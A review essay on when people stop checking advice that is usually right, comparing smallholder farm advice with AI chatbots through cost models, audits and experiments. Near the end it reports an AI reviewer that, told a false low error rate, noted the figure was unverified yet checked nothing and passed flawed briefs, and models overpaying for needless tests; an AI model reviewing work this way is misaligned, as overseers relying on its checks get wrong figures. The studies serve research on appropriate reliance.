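# Why users stop checking AI advice that is usually right, with evidence from farm advice

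## What does it mean to check advice, and who advises farmers?

People who take advice from a source that is usually right can act on each answer or test it first. Engineers and psychologists have studied that choice for decades among pilots and plant operators who monitor automatic systems. Economists have studied a version of it among farmers, who buy seed and chemicals largely on other people's word, and AI researchers now study it among chatbot users. One hypothesis recurs in all three fields, that after enough right answers users stop checking and miss the occasional wrong one. Some of the evidence points the other way. The evidence is also hard to interpret, because many studies measure whether people trust or follow advice and infer from that whether they check it.

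### One question and four advisers

Suppose a farmer with two acres of maize finds fall armyworm, a caterpillar that feeds inside the young leaves, and wants to know which pesticide to buy and how much to mix into a tank of water.

An extension agent, a field adviser usually paid by a government or charity to teach farmers methods, can inspect the damage in the maize before answering. To check the answer, the farmer could compare it with a leaflet, a radio programme or a demonstration plot where someone has already sprayed the product. Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock Development, in its *Draft Kenya Agricultural Data, Information and Digital Policy* (2026), lists all of these among the channels that carry advice to farmers. The plot may be a bus ride away, so the check can take most of a day while the caterpillars go on eating. The farmer may still not know which advice is wrong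 if two sources disagree, and the ministry warns that farmers receive inconsistent, outdated and unverified messages where many providers work without common guidance. The farmer learns within days whether the caterpillars have died, and some months later, at harvest, how well the crop survived.

Input dealers sell seed, fertiliser and pesticide, and often advise farmers on how to use them. According to Nation.Africa's *Farmers buy the wrong pesticides, this is why*, many Kenyan farmers first respond to a pest by going to the dealer's shop, which works well if they already know which product to ask for. Those farmers have little need of the dealer's advice. Dealers also profit from selling the products they recommend. The easiest way to check their advice is to read the label on the bottle, which should name the crop, the pest and the dose. This takes a minute and costs nothing, but it only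 works if the farmer knows the language and the bottle contains what the label says. The farmer can also walk to a second shop, but that dealer has stock to sell too. The result takes as long to appear as before, and if the treatment fails, the farmer can't tell by looking at the field whether the product was watered down or the recommendation was bad.

Digital advisory services give farm advice by phone call, text message, app or chatbot. In one form, a recorded phone service, the farmer dials a number, presses keys to pick maize and then pests, and hears a message that an agronomist made for a whole district. The farmer can replay the message but cannot ask whether the dose changes for larger caterpillars. They can still check the advice against the label or with the shop or neighbours, and asking neighbours is free. But neighbours who dialled the same number heard the same recording, so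 their agreement adds no information. *Grounding AI in practice* (Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju, 2025) describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups in which farmers already reason through advice together, and agreement there also adds nothing if the members are repeating the same source. A neighbour who sprayed last week is more useful because they can show the result. Otherwise the farmer has to wait days to see whether the caterpillars die and months to see the harvest.

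Farmers can ask an AI chatbot questions in their own words. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes smallholders who get guidance on crops and pests in local languages on basic smartphones. A farmer with mobile data and some practice could compare the answer with a web page or another service in a few minutes, faster than walking to a second shop or taking a bus to a demonstration plot. But the farmer can't easily tell from the answer itself when to check, because correct and invented responses can be equally fluent and confident, as Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin note in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Nor does a quick answer shorten the wait to see whether the advice worked, since caterpillars still take days to die and maize still takes months to ripen.

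Few farmers can put the question to all four. According to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, most countries have one extension agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers. Davis and colleagues write that the recommended ratio is about one to 500, but that in many countries the real one is more like one to 5,000. In January 2026 the Nigerian broadcaster AIT put Nigeria's ratio at one to 10,000 in *Lack Of Extension Services Stunts Agriculture Development, Food Security In Nigeria*. An agent who made four farm visits on each of 250 working days would make 1,000 visits a year. At that rate, each farm would get one visit a year if there were one agent per 1,000 farmers, one every five years at one per 5,000, and one every ten years at Nigeria's ratio.

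Nakuru county in Kenya does well by these standards, with one officer for 1,143 farmers. Yet according to its draft extension policy, a shortage of officers still leads to fewer farm visits and slow responses to disease outbreaks, as Nation.Africa's *How a new agricultural extension policy could transform farming in Nakuru* reports. In Uganda, fewer than one farming household in four has received any extension advice, according to an estimate on the PlantwisePlus Blog. Phones have not closed the gap. In many countries of sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than 10 percent of farmers use digital agricultural technology, according to the World Bank. So when a farmer acts on a dealer's advice without a second opinion, the reason may be that none was ever available, and it would be a mistake to count that as losing the habit of checking.

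### Checking, reliance, trust and calibration

Checking, or verification, means testing a piece of advice against something independent of the adviser before acting on it. Looking at the field a week after spraying is instead ground-truth feedback, which means learning the correct answer after the decision. Asking the same dealer twice isn't checking either, because the second answer comes from the same adviser. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) lists regenerating a chatbot's response, asking it to explain its reasoning, and consulting outside sources as quick ways for users to cross-check. Only consulting outside sources counts as checking under the definition above, because a second answer from the same model may well repeat the first one's mistake.

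Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish attempted from successful verification. A farmer who reads the label in a language she half knows has attempted a check but may still miss that the product is for a different pest.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on advice, and it can be high or low whether or not the user checks. Trust is the user's belief that the adviser will be right and means well, and researchers usually measure it by survey. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 paper on how people choose among AI advisers, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system, whereas reliance varies from case to case.

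Calibration is the match between how much a user relies on an adviser and how often the adviser is right. It is only part of the goal, because a user can match the adviser's record without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an adviser gives 100 answers and 90 are right. A user who acts on all of them acts on ten wrong ones. Another user, knowing the adviser's record, acts on 90 answers picked at random. On average, 81 of those are right and nine are wrong. This user's reliance matches the record exactly, but it avoids only one wrong answer and misses nine right ones. To do better, a user has to identify the wrong answers, either by knowing where the adviser tends to fail or by checking.

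Trust, reliance and not checking are different things, and some people trust advice and still check it. Pyae surveyed 153 chatbot users, most of them students and two thirds of them daily users. About 67 percent agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and 37 percent agreed that they generally trust the answers. The correlation between the two was almost exactly zero (r = .01, with a 95 percent interval from −.15 to +.17). If trusting users had a strong tendency to check less, it would have shown up in these results.

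That result calls for caution because Pyae measured each attitude with a single survey question, drew volunteers from technology-oriented online communities, and relied on their own reports of double-checking, which may overstate how often they do it. When Pyae dropped five respondents who had given the same answer to every item, the correlation moved to −.12, so a modest link in the expected direction remains possible. More important, Pyae surveyed people only once, so the data compare different people and can't show whether one person's checking falls as their trust grows, which is what the hypothesis predicts.

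Other people follow advice they distrust. A farmer may suspect that the dealer is clearing old stock but buy the pesticide anyway, because the next shop is two hours away and pests are already eating the leaves. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system. Others stop using the source altogether. A farmer who stops calling a phone service after two bad messages no longer relies on its advice or checks it. In a study that measured only how often people follow advice, this would look like growing caution, but the farmer has given up the service's good advice along with the bad.

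The same ambiguity affects figures that look reassuring. *Pesticide use in Maize and Tomato Production* reports on a survey of 600 farmers, some of whom used plant clinics, where a "plant doctor" diagnoses crop problems. Clinic users' practice matched the plant doctors' recommendations in over 80 percent of cases. That probably shows high reliance on a human adviser, though some farmers might have sprayed the same thing without advice. It doesn't show whether any of them tested the recommendation first.

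Research on AI has a similar gap. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed studies of people using AI to complete tasks and found that nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few directly measured skepticism or verification. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), which looks at financial advice, recommends measuring trust and reliance separately and, where possible, observing whether users accept, reject or verify the advice. Records of real conversations help only partly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they preserve what a user types next but mostly omit what the user privately believed and later decided. A chat record would not show, for example, that a user looked up the answer in another browser tab.

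### Four features of intermittent reliability

An adviser is intermittently reliable when it is usually right but sometimes wrong, and the user cannot easily predict when it will be wrong. Such advisers can still differ greatly, mainly in four ways.

How often a user gets wrong advice depends partly on the adviser's error rate. Someone who asks ten questions a season will get about two wrong answers a season from an adviser that is wrong one time in five. If the adviser is wrong one time in 200, they will wait an average of 20 seasons for the first wrong answer.

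Errors may also cluster. Two dealers can each get five answers in 100 wrong, one at random and the other only on a pest that has just arrived in the district. The second dealer's errors are much easier to guard against, but only for a farmer who has worked out that they concern the new pest and checks those answers. Other farmers can't tell the two dealers apart. AI systems seem to resemble the second dealer at least in part. Blanchard and colleagues cite 2024 work by Farquhar and others, which found that language models' invented answers cluster near the limits of the models' knowledge.

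Checking advice also depends on whether the user can see the error. If the recommended dose of pesticide is too weak, the farmer notices because the caterpillars survive. But if it is twice what the job needs, the caterpillars die, the maize stands, and the advice looks excellent. The farmer has wasted money and handled more poison than necessary, and nothing in the field shows it. A user in that position can go for years without realizing that an adviser is often wrong.

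The last factor is how long an error takes to show. A programmer who pastes in faulty code may get an error message in seconds. A spray's failure shows within days, but poor seed may not be noticeable until harvest. Delay matters partly because rain, soil and the farmer's own work also affect the crop in the meantime.

### Farm advice and chatbot use compared

Farming is a useful setting for studying reliance on advice because farmers buy inputs and take advice season after season, often from the same person. This gives reliance time to form and errors time to disturb it. Farmers also have a lot to lose. Nation Online's *AI bridges extension gap* (2026) reports that experts in Malawi attribute at least 40 percent of the country's crop losses to pests and diseases, and for smallholders those losses mean hunger. Economists have also run randomised trials in farming, assigning an advisory service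 or a new input by lottery so that differences between the groups have a clear cause. Long field trials of this kind are still scarce for chatbots.

The largest limit of this comparison is that farmers gain experience with advice much more slowly than chatbot users. A farmer gets one or two harvests a year. With two seasons a year, a farmer who asks one pesticide question each season will ask 40 in 20 years. A chatbot user who asks ten questions a day will ask 40 in four days. If both advisers are wrong one time in 20, each user will get about two wrong answers, but the farmer's will be spread over 20 years.

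People also differ in which second sources they can consult. Malawi's smallholders depended entirely on government extension workers for agronomic advice until recently, according to Nation Online, while an office worker with a chatbot can also consult search engines, colleagues and other chatbots. Pyae similarly contrasts everyday chat, where a cross-check is quick, with many of the settings in older research on automated decision aids, where users had practically no way to verify a recommendation at the moment of deciding.

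These differences affect what we can learn from each kind of evidence. When farmers don't check advice, the difficulty of checking is often enough to explain why. When chatbot users stop making a check that takes 30 seconds, difficulty is a weaker explanation, and habit or misplaced confidence is a stronger one. A farmer using a chatbot falls between the two cases, because he can get answers at any hour but, for most questions about a field, has only a harvest or two a year to judge them by.

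## When is checking worth its cost, and how can a careful user stop too soon?

Checking is worth its cost when the error rate the user expects, multiplied by the loss from acting on a wrong answer, is greater than the cost of the check, because a check saves something only when the advice is wrong. In an invented example, the wrong pesticide would cost a farmer 1,000 shillings' worth of maize, and asking a second source costs 20 shillings. If the farmer expects the dealer to be wrong one time in ten, asking saves 100 shillings on average, well above its cost. If the farmer expects one wrong answer in 100, the average saving is only 10 shillings, so asking isn't worth it. The break-even error rate is 20 divided by 1,000, or 2 percent.

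### Checks that miss errors

This assumes that a check catches every error, and many checks don't. If the second source would catch only half of the dealer's mistakes, the expected saving is half as large, and asking is worthwhile only if the dealer is wrong more than 4 percent of the time. People who are worse at checking therefore have less reason to check.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, apply this logic to workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In their model, it may be sensible for a worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors not to check at all, and a small difference in skill can separate people who check carefully from people who never do. To illustrate how one might estimate this skill, they use the records of a single clinician who diagnosed 38 cases. The clinician got about 45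 percent fully right alone and about 40 percent with the AI's help, which took roughly a third less time. By the model's estimate, the clinician caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors.

A check is also worthless if its result can't change what the user does. A farmer who will spray the only product in the shop regardless gains nothing by asking a second source. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works out when a check is worthwhile for AI agents that must decide whether to act on stored information. When little is at stake, the agent should simply act. When the stakes are high and the check is unreliable, it should not use the information, because even information that passes may be too risky to act on. The paper places the cases where an imperfect check is worthwhile between those two, though there may be none if the check is too burdensome.

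### Forty-one clean checks

This example keeps the invented loss of 1,000 and checking cost of 20, and again assumes that a check catches every error. A new user expects the adviser to be wrong 10 percent of the time but isn't sure. A Beta(1,9) distribution represents this belief as if the user had already seen ten answers, one of them wrong. Each answer they check adds to that count. After 40 checks that find no errors, the count is one wrong answer in 50, or exactly 2 percent. After 41, it is one in 51, just below the 2 percent threshold, so the user stops checking.

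This user has followed the rule faithfully and may still be wrong. An adviser with a true error rate of 5 percent will pass 41 checks in a row about 12 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 3 percent will do so about 29 percent of the time. At both rates, checking is still worth its cost. At 5 percent, each unchecked answer costs the user 50 on average, which a check costing 20 would have prevented. A few more users catch one error and stop after 91 checks in all, once enough right answers have brought the average back down. They add about two percentage points to the share who stop wrongly at a true rate of 5 percent and eight points at 3 percent.

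When a user who started from this prior stops checking, their average estimate of the error rate is below the 2 percent threshold, but they should still think there is a 36 percent chance that the true rate is above it.

Checks that miss errors make it easier to stop too soon, because a clean result is weaker evidence that the answer was right. With the earlier check that catches half of all mistakes and has a threshold of 4 percent, a user who takes each clean result as proof of a right answer will stop after only 16 clean results. If the adviser is wrong 10 percent of the time, this check finds an error in only 1 of 20 tries on average, so the user has about a 44 percent chance of seeing 16 clean results in a row.

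One way to reduce the risk of stopping too soon is to require more evidence first. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) suggests checking until the user can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below the threshold. This takes roughly three divided by the threshold in consecutive error-free checks, or 149 checks for a threshold of 2 percent. An adviser that is wrong 3 percent of the time would pass all 149 only about once in 100 tries, compared with 29 in 100 for the run of 41. But the extra 108 checks cost 2,160, so they make sense only for someone who will use the adviser a great deal.

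Runs this long are also impractical for most farmers. At two questions a year, even the run of 41 takes about 20 years. A farmer who stops checking a dealer after three seasons has had too few clean checks to justify stopping, unless they already trusted the dealer almost completely or found checking expensive. A regular chatbot user could make 41 checks in days. But their questions will probably vary, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that users carry beliefs about an AI from one kind of task to another. Forty-one clean checks on spelling might therefore lead a user to stop checking arithmetic too.

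### Why the mistake lasts

A user who has wrongly stopped checking could recover if errors came to light anyway. But if only checking reveals errors, the user's estimate of the error rate stays at one in 51 however many answers they act on. It stays there even if the adviser gets worse, for example because a dealer starts to stock an unfamiliar product or a company changes the model behind its chatbot. If the true error rate rose to 20 percent, each unchecked answer would cost 200 on average, ten times the cost of a check, and the user would have no new reason to check.

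The same difficulty arises for software that checks AI answers. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes an algorithm that chooses among verifiers that use few resources and vary in quality. It can check whether they were right only by using more resources to get the true answer.

Unchecked use may even raise a user's confidence, if they count every answer that caused no visible trouble as right. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, built this into a simulation of 400 people who repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked or verify it. Verifying shows them whether the answer is right, while accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker signal, biased in the AI's favour. Biswas then let them see how many of their neighbours were accepting answers unchecked, and made doing so more attractive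 as more neighbours did it. An index of their reliance on faulty answers rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. The simulation doesn't measure how strongly real people copy their neighbours, but it shows how a few people's decision to stop checking could spread.

A more far-sighted user would partly avoid the trap. The rule so far compares the cost of a check with what it saves on one answer, but a check also improves later decisions. In the invented example, the 42nd check costs 0.39 more than it is expected to save on the current answer. It also has a one in 51 chance of finding an error, which would send the user back to checking, and that chance is worth about 0.36 on each later answer. So the 42nd check is worth making even if the user plans to ask only two more questions.

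Someone who looks further ahead will check for longer and so stop wrongly less often, but may still do so. Economists know this problem from *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974), in which a shop has to learn from its own sales which of several prices is best. Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never find out, because at some point further experiments cost more than they are expected to earn. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), this kind of result depends on the decision-maker caring less about later rewards than about present ones. A decision-maker who values both equally and follows the equivalent policy does eventually learn the truth.

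People who consider only the decision in front of them do worse. In the models in *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), such people choose one after another and learn from the results of earlier choices, and there is a real chance that all but a few end up with the worse option. A village could get stuck in the same way if each farmer sensibly leaves the checking to someone else.

### Errors that show themselves

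By contrast, when the user always learns the right answer, whether or not they checked, they will discover the adviser's errors just by acting on its answers. If the adviser is wrong 5 percent of the time and the user acts on every answer, they will meet their first error after 20 uses on average. They will suffer the loss from that error, but they will also learn from it.

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, describes people who judge claims with an AI assistant's help and then always read a correct explanation from another source. As in the calculation for the 41 checks, what people hear about the assistant's accuracy counts as a certain number of past answers, and each new answer is added to the total. But here, people who have stopped checking still see every mistake, so their estimate of the error rate rises again and they become more likely to check the next claim.

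Users who get feedback of this kind can still accept wrong advice in the meantime. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had doctors make a series of 30 diagnoses with advice from a simulated AI, and told them the correct answer after each one. The doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. But their trust could change after every case, because they learned of mistakes without having to check anything.

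Some errors in farm advice are easier to notice than others. A farmer can see within days that a dose was too weak, but one who has stopped reading labels may never discover an overdose.

### Auditing a fixed share

If errors aren't visible without checking, the user can keep getting evidence through a random audit, checking a fixed share of answers chosen by chance, however trustworthy the adviser seems. If the audit share is *a* and the error rate is *e*, the chance that an answer is both wrong and audited is *a* × *e*, so it takes 1/(*a* × *e*) uses on average to catch an error. With an audit share of 10 percent, that is 200 uses if the adviser is wrong 5 percent of the time, and 50 uses if it is wrong 20 percent of the time. If checking catches only half of the errors in the audited answers, both numbers double.

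The audit is cheap, at an average of 2 per answer in the invented example, but it catches errors slowly. Each wrong answer has a one in ten chance of being checked, so on average nine get through before the first is caught, whatever the error rate. At 1,000 each, those nine cost 9,000. Auditing half of all answers lets only one through on average before the first is caught, but the checks cost five times as much. Without any audit, the losses could continue indefinitely.

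Catching one error is usually enough to correct the mistake of stopping too soon. If the user who stopped after 41 clean checks finds an error in any of the next 48 audits, their estimate of the error rate goes back above 2 percent and they resume full checking. If the true error rate is 5 percent, they have about a 91 percent chance of finding an error in those audits. An adviser that gets worse after years of good service is harder to deal with, because one new error hardly changes the average of a long clean record. A user who thinks the adviser may have changed should give old checks less weight.

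A chatbot user who asks ten questions a day reaches 200 uses in 20 days, while the farmer who asks two questions a year would need a century. An audit by one farmer is therefore nearly useless, but 100 such farmers who asked the same dealer and shared what they found would reach 200 uses in a year.

### How much to check, and when

A user can glance at an answer or spend an hour checking it. Lijo's model accounts for this by treating a check as a search. In the main example, a worker takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one and ten minutes to repair it, while a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking saves time on average if more than 0.85 percent of the AI's drafts are wrong. The best length of check is about 12 minutes if 10 percent of drafts are wrong, but under one minute if 1 percent are.

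A worker who follows the model exactly lets through errors in 0.85 percent of drafts whether the AI is wrong 2 percent or 30 percent of the time, because they look longer when they expect more mistakes. A more accurate AI saves them time but doesn't reduce the errors in the finished work until it is accurate enough not to check. Making checks easier reduces the errors that get through. The constant error rate depends on the assumptions that a check can always miss something and that the worker decides beforehand how long to look.

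A quick look can also help the user decide whether a thorough check is necessary. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) models a system that scores each answer with a quick check, then accepts it, rejects it or sends it for a strong check. The system weighs the resources strong checks use against the risk of accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. For a farmer, the quick check might be looking at the label, and the strong one might be calling an agronomist if the label leaves the farmer unsure.

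When to check matters most when an AI agent carries out a long task in which each step builds on the last. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise such agents. When the result looked wrong, they usually went back to the beginning, searched step by step for the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Checking after every step avoids this but is tedious. Zhou and colleagues calculate which checkpoints minimise total time, based on how likely each step is to go wrong and how long it takes to confirm a step, find an error and redo the work. Waiting until the end is risky because an agent that gets each of eight steps right 87.5 percent of the time finishes without an error only about one time in three.

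In a test of the schedule, 48 people supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The schedule cut the average time per task by 13.5 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with a single check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. Nearly all of the benefit came from catching early errors, which made tasks about 29 percent faster. When the error came late, the extra checkpoints made tasks 4.5 percent slower.

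In this model, the user always confirms the final result and so keeps getting evidence about the agent's accuracy, unlike someone who has stopped checking altogether. But the only loss in the model is time. An agent that books the wrong flight or deletes a file does damage that redoing the task doesn't repair. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

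### When it is right to stop

Users are often right to stop checking. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued this about computer users who ignore security advice. If an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, a precaution that takes every user more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack does. AI systems can also check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it, and not testing was the best choice in 32. In one of those 32, a test costing 0.30 reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models paid for it.

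Someone who skips checks that aren't worth the effort will miss an error now and then, so a missed error doesn't prove complacency. Complacency is a drop in monitoring to a level at which failures go unnoticed. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares people's monitoring in a flight simulation with the best strategy available to them. Applied to earlier data, this comparison showed that people with constantly reliable automation monitored it more wastefully than others at first but became more efficient over time, which doesn't look like complacency. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), AI users said their checking depended on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI, although they didn't always notice when their checking had lapsed.

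The strength of the objection depends mainly on the stakes. If a wrong answer costs 100 and a check still costs 20, checking pays only above an error rate of 20 percent, so a user who expects an error rate of 10 percent should never start. If a wrong answer costs 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.2 percent, and the same user needs 491 checks in a row without an error before stopping. An adviser that is wrong 5 percent of the time has practically no chance of passing that many checks, but one that is wrong 0.3 percent of the time has about a 23 percent chance. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, sets the stakes at 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for simple explanations of everyday matters. Its simulated users accept everything when the stakes are zero.

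Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on who bears the loss. Herley's users risked little by being careless, partly because American banks absorbed almost all the losses from online fraud. In Huang and colleagues' model, an employer may lose more from a mistake than the worker who let it through, so skipping a check can be right for the worker but wrong for the employer. A farmer who sprays the wrong product loses their own maize, so they can't justify skipping a check on the grounds that someone else bears the loss.

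Finally, a user needs a good estimate of the AI's error rate to decide whether to check, and overestimating the AI's reliability can waste more time than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed errors, if more than about 8.5 percent of drafts are wrong. A worker who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only seven minutes.

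Lijo also tested this on an AI model that reviewed financial briefs written by another AI. The reviewer's instructions set a price for each lookup and each missed error, which made a full check worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5 percent. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it nearly always checked everything or nothing, and it switched between the two at about the right rate. Lijo then told it that 3 percent of briefs contained an error, when 30 percent did. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the writer's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3 percent figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

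## Which patterns of error lead people to stop checking?

The simplest pattern that leads people to cut back on checking is that a check usually finds nothing. The careful user in the invented example stopped after 41 checks that found no errors. People in laboratory experiments cut back much sooner, sometimes after two or three tries, and many don't resume even when they see every error.

### Checks that seldom pay

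*Click Or Skip* (Roth, Wänke and Erev, 2016) reports four experiments on people who could check before they chose. The first imitated a car-rental contract that might hide a charge, and 48 people made the same choice 100 times on a computer. If they accepted the contract unchecked, they had a 90 percent chance of gaining 2 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 11. Each check used up 1 point and cancelled any hidden charge. Checking therefore saved 11 points one time in ten, or 1.1 points on average, slightly more than the 1 point it used.

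Nobody told the participants these numbers. After each choice, the screen showed what they had earned and what the other button would have earned, so they saw every hidden charge whether or not they had checked.

On the first trial, 71 percent of participants checked. The share fell to 54 percent on the second trial and 23 percent on the third. This early drop makes sense because, at these odds, about 81 percent of people would meet no hidden charge in the first two trials and would learn only that checking loses them a point. But the average participant met about ten charges over all 100 trials and still checked only 41 percent of the time. Full feedback should lead a careful user to start checking again, but it doesn't guarantee that real people will.

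Roth and colleagues attribute this to the underweighting of rare events, which means that, after experience, people choose as if uncommon outcomes were less likely than they are. In their model, a person recalls a few past trials at random before each choice, works out which button would have earned more in those trials, and presses it. The number of trials recalled varies from one to nine.

Suppose a person recalls five trials. The chance that none of them contains a hidden charge is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. In that case, checking seems to have wasted a point every time, so the person skips it. In the other 41 percent of cases, the person remembers at least one charge. One is enough to make them check, because a check would have left them 10 points better off on that trial and only 1 point worse off on each of the other four. Someone who always recalled five trials would check 41 percent of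 the time, which happens to be the average in the experiment. The full model, in which the number of recalled trials varies, predicted 34 percent.

The same arithmetic suggests that people will check a better adviser less, even when the stakes justify checking. Someone who recalls five answers will recall no errors 77 percent of the time if the adviser is wrong one time in 20, and 95 percent of the time if it is wrong one time in 100. When people recall no errors, the size of the possible loss doesn't affect whether they check.

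On its own, the contract experiment is weak evidence of a bias, because checking was only slightly better than not checking. Checking broke even if one contract in 11 had a hidden charge, and the true rate was one in ten. There was about a 45 percent chance that a person would meet nine or fewer charges in 100 trials and so would have earned more by never checking. On average, always checking would have earned only 10 points more than never checking, a difference worth about five US cents.

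The other experiments provide stronger evidence. In two of them, Roth and colleagues reversed the odds, so that checking usually gained a point but left people 10 points worse off one time in ten. One version imitated a driver looking at text messages as they arrive, which is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous. People should have skipped the check, but they checked about 64 percent of the time. They checked too much when a check usually gained a point and too little when it usually wasted one, so laziness can't explain both results.

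In the fourth experiment, the options' average payoffs were further apart. Forty people could take a gamble that won 10 points one time in ten and otherwise lost 1, take a certain zero, or pay half a point on average to find out whether the gamble would win. Checking would earn an average of 0.5 points per trial, against 0.1 for the gamble and nothing for the certain zero. But on any single trial, one of the unchecked options would have done better, because checking led to the same outcome minus its cost. People checked only 17.7 percent of the time.

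Roth and colleagues then tried two ways of making checking more attractive, each of which raised the average earnings from checking to 0.9 points. When they cut the cost of checking to a fifth, the checking rate rose to 27.3 percent. When they left the cost alone and added a bonus of 0.4 points for every check, the rate rose to 60 percent. Checking was the best choice on 75 percent of trials with the bonus, but on none with the lower cost.

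| Version of the gamble | Average earnings from checking | Trials on which checking was the best choice | How often people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cost | 0.5 points | 0% | 17.7% |
| One fifth of the cost | 0.9 points | 0% | 27.3% |
| Original cost plus a bonus | 0.9 points | 75% | 60% |

Uncertainty about the odds can't explain this. At the lower cost, anyone who met at least two winning gambles in 100 trials would have earned more by always checking than by always taking the certain zero. Practically everyone would meet that many, yet people still skipped the check nearly three times in four. They seem to have responded much more to how often a check paid off than to what it earned on average.

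These results come from a narrow setting. The sums were small, the feedback was complete and immediate, and in the first three experiments people made all 100 choices within half an hour. Roth and colleagues cite work by Danziger and others in which consumers made only one choice a day and still underweighted rare events, so the effect doesn't depend on rapid clicking. But a farmer's choices are months apart. People also varied widely in the contract experiment, where some behaved as if they recalled a single trial and others as if they recalled at least 55.

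### Advice that protects against rare losses

Underweighting rare events can also turn people against good advice. In *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024) had people choose between two buttons 100 times. One button was marked as the recommended choice for most users, and it earned 0.1 points more than the other on average. For some participants, it earned 0.1 points more on every trial. For the rest, it protected against a rare loss, earning 1 point less than the other button on 90 percent of trials and 10 points more on the other 10 percent.

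In the first of two studies, with 180 people, the recommendation was always better for one group, which accepted it 88 percent of the time. For the other group, it protected against rare losses, and they accepted it only 36 percent of the time. The two groups together had started at 73 percent. In the second study, with 165 people, the computer selected the recommended option in advance, so accepting it took no effort. The averages were almost the same, at 89 and 33 percent. In the protected group, acceptance fell to 38 percent by the third trial.

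The recommended button switched sides at random, so people who ignored the label would have picked it half the time. The protected group picked it less often. They had learned to avoid the recommended button because the other one paid more on nine trials out of ten.

An adviser who takes rare losses into account may lose followers to one who ignores them. Erev, Roth and Sonsino tested almost exactly this in *Decisions From Valuations of Unknown Payoff Distributions*. Participants chose whether to take a series of lotteries, with advice from two expert systems. One gave the lottery's true average value, and the other ignored the unlikely outcome and gave the usual one. Experience made people less inclined to follow the system that gave the true average. An extension agent who recommends a seed treatment against a disease that comes one year in ten has a similar problem, because farmers who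 skip the treatment save money in the other nine years.

All this assumes that people recall a bad outcome no more readily than an ordinary one. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues otherwise.

In that paper's model, people remember an outcome more strongly the further it is from what they are used to, so they take a catastrophe into account even when they can consider only a few outcomes. This may matter for a lost harvest even if a loss of 11 points in a game is too mild to have the same effect. If the model is right, people should be more likely to keep checking advice when its rare errors are disastrous than when they are minor.

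Researchers have also not settled what people do immediately after a rare event. Yang, Thoma and colleagues note in *On the nature of recency after rare event in decisions from experience* that, after a rare win, people were more likely to repeat the winning choice in some earlier studies and less likely in others.

### Steady and changing reliability

Older research seems to contradict this, because it found that people watched an inconsistent system more closely than a consistent one. It began with worries that airline pilots trusted their instruments too much. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions,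 which the participants had to catch themselves.

For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and equally well whether or not the system's reliability changed.

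*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about an experiment of the same design with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute period. The system caught 14 at its best, or 87.5 percent, and nine at its worst, or about 56 percent. The researchers warned participants that the system wasn't completely reliable but asked them to concentrate on steering and fuel. If nobody caught a malfunction, it corrected itself after ten seconds, so a participant who missed one might never find out.

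At first, the two groups caught failures at about the same rate. After 40 minutes, people with the changing system were catching more than 80 percent of its failures, while people with the constant system were still catching few. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic system without fixing the gauges. The constant-system group then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other group.

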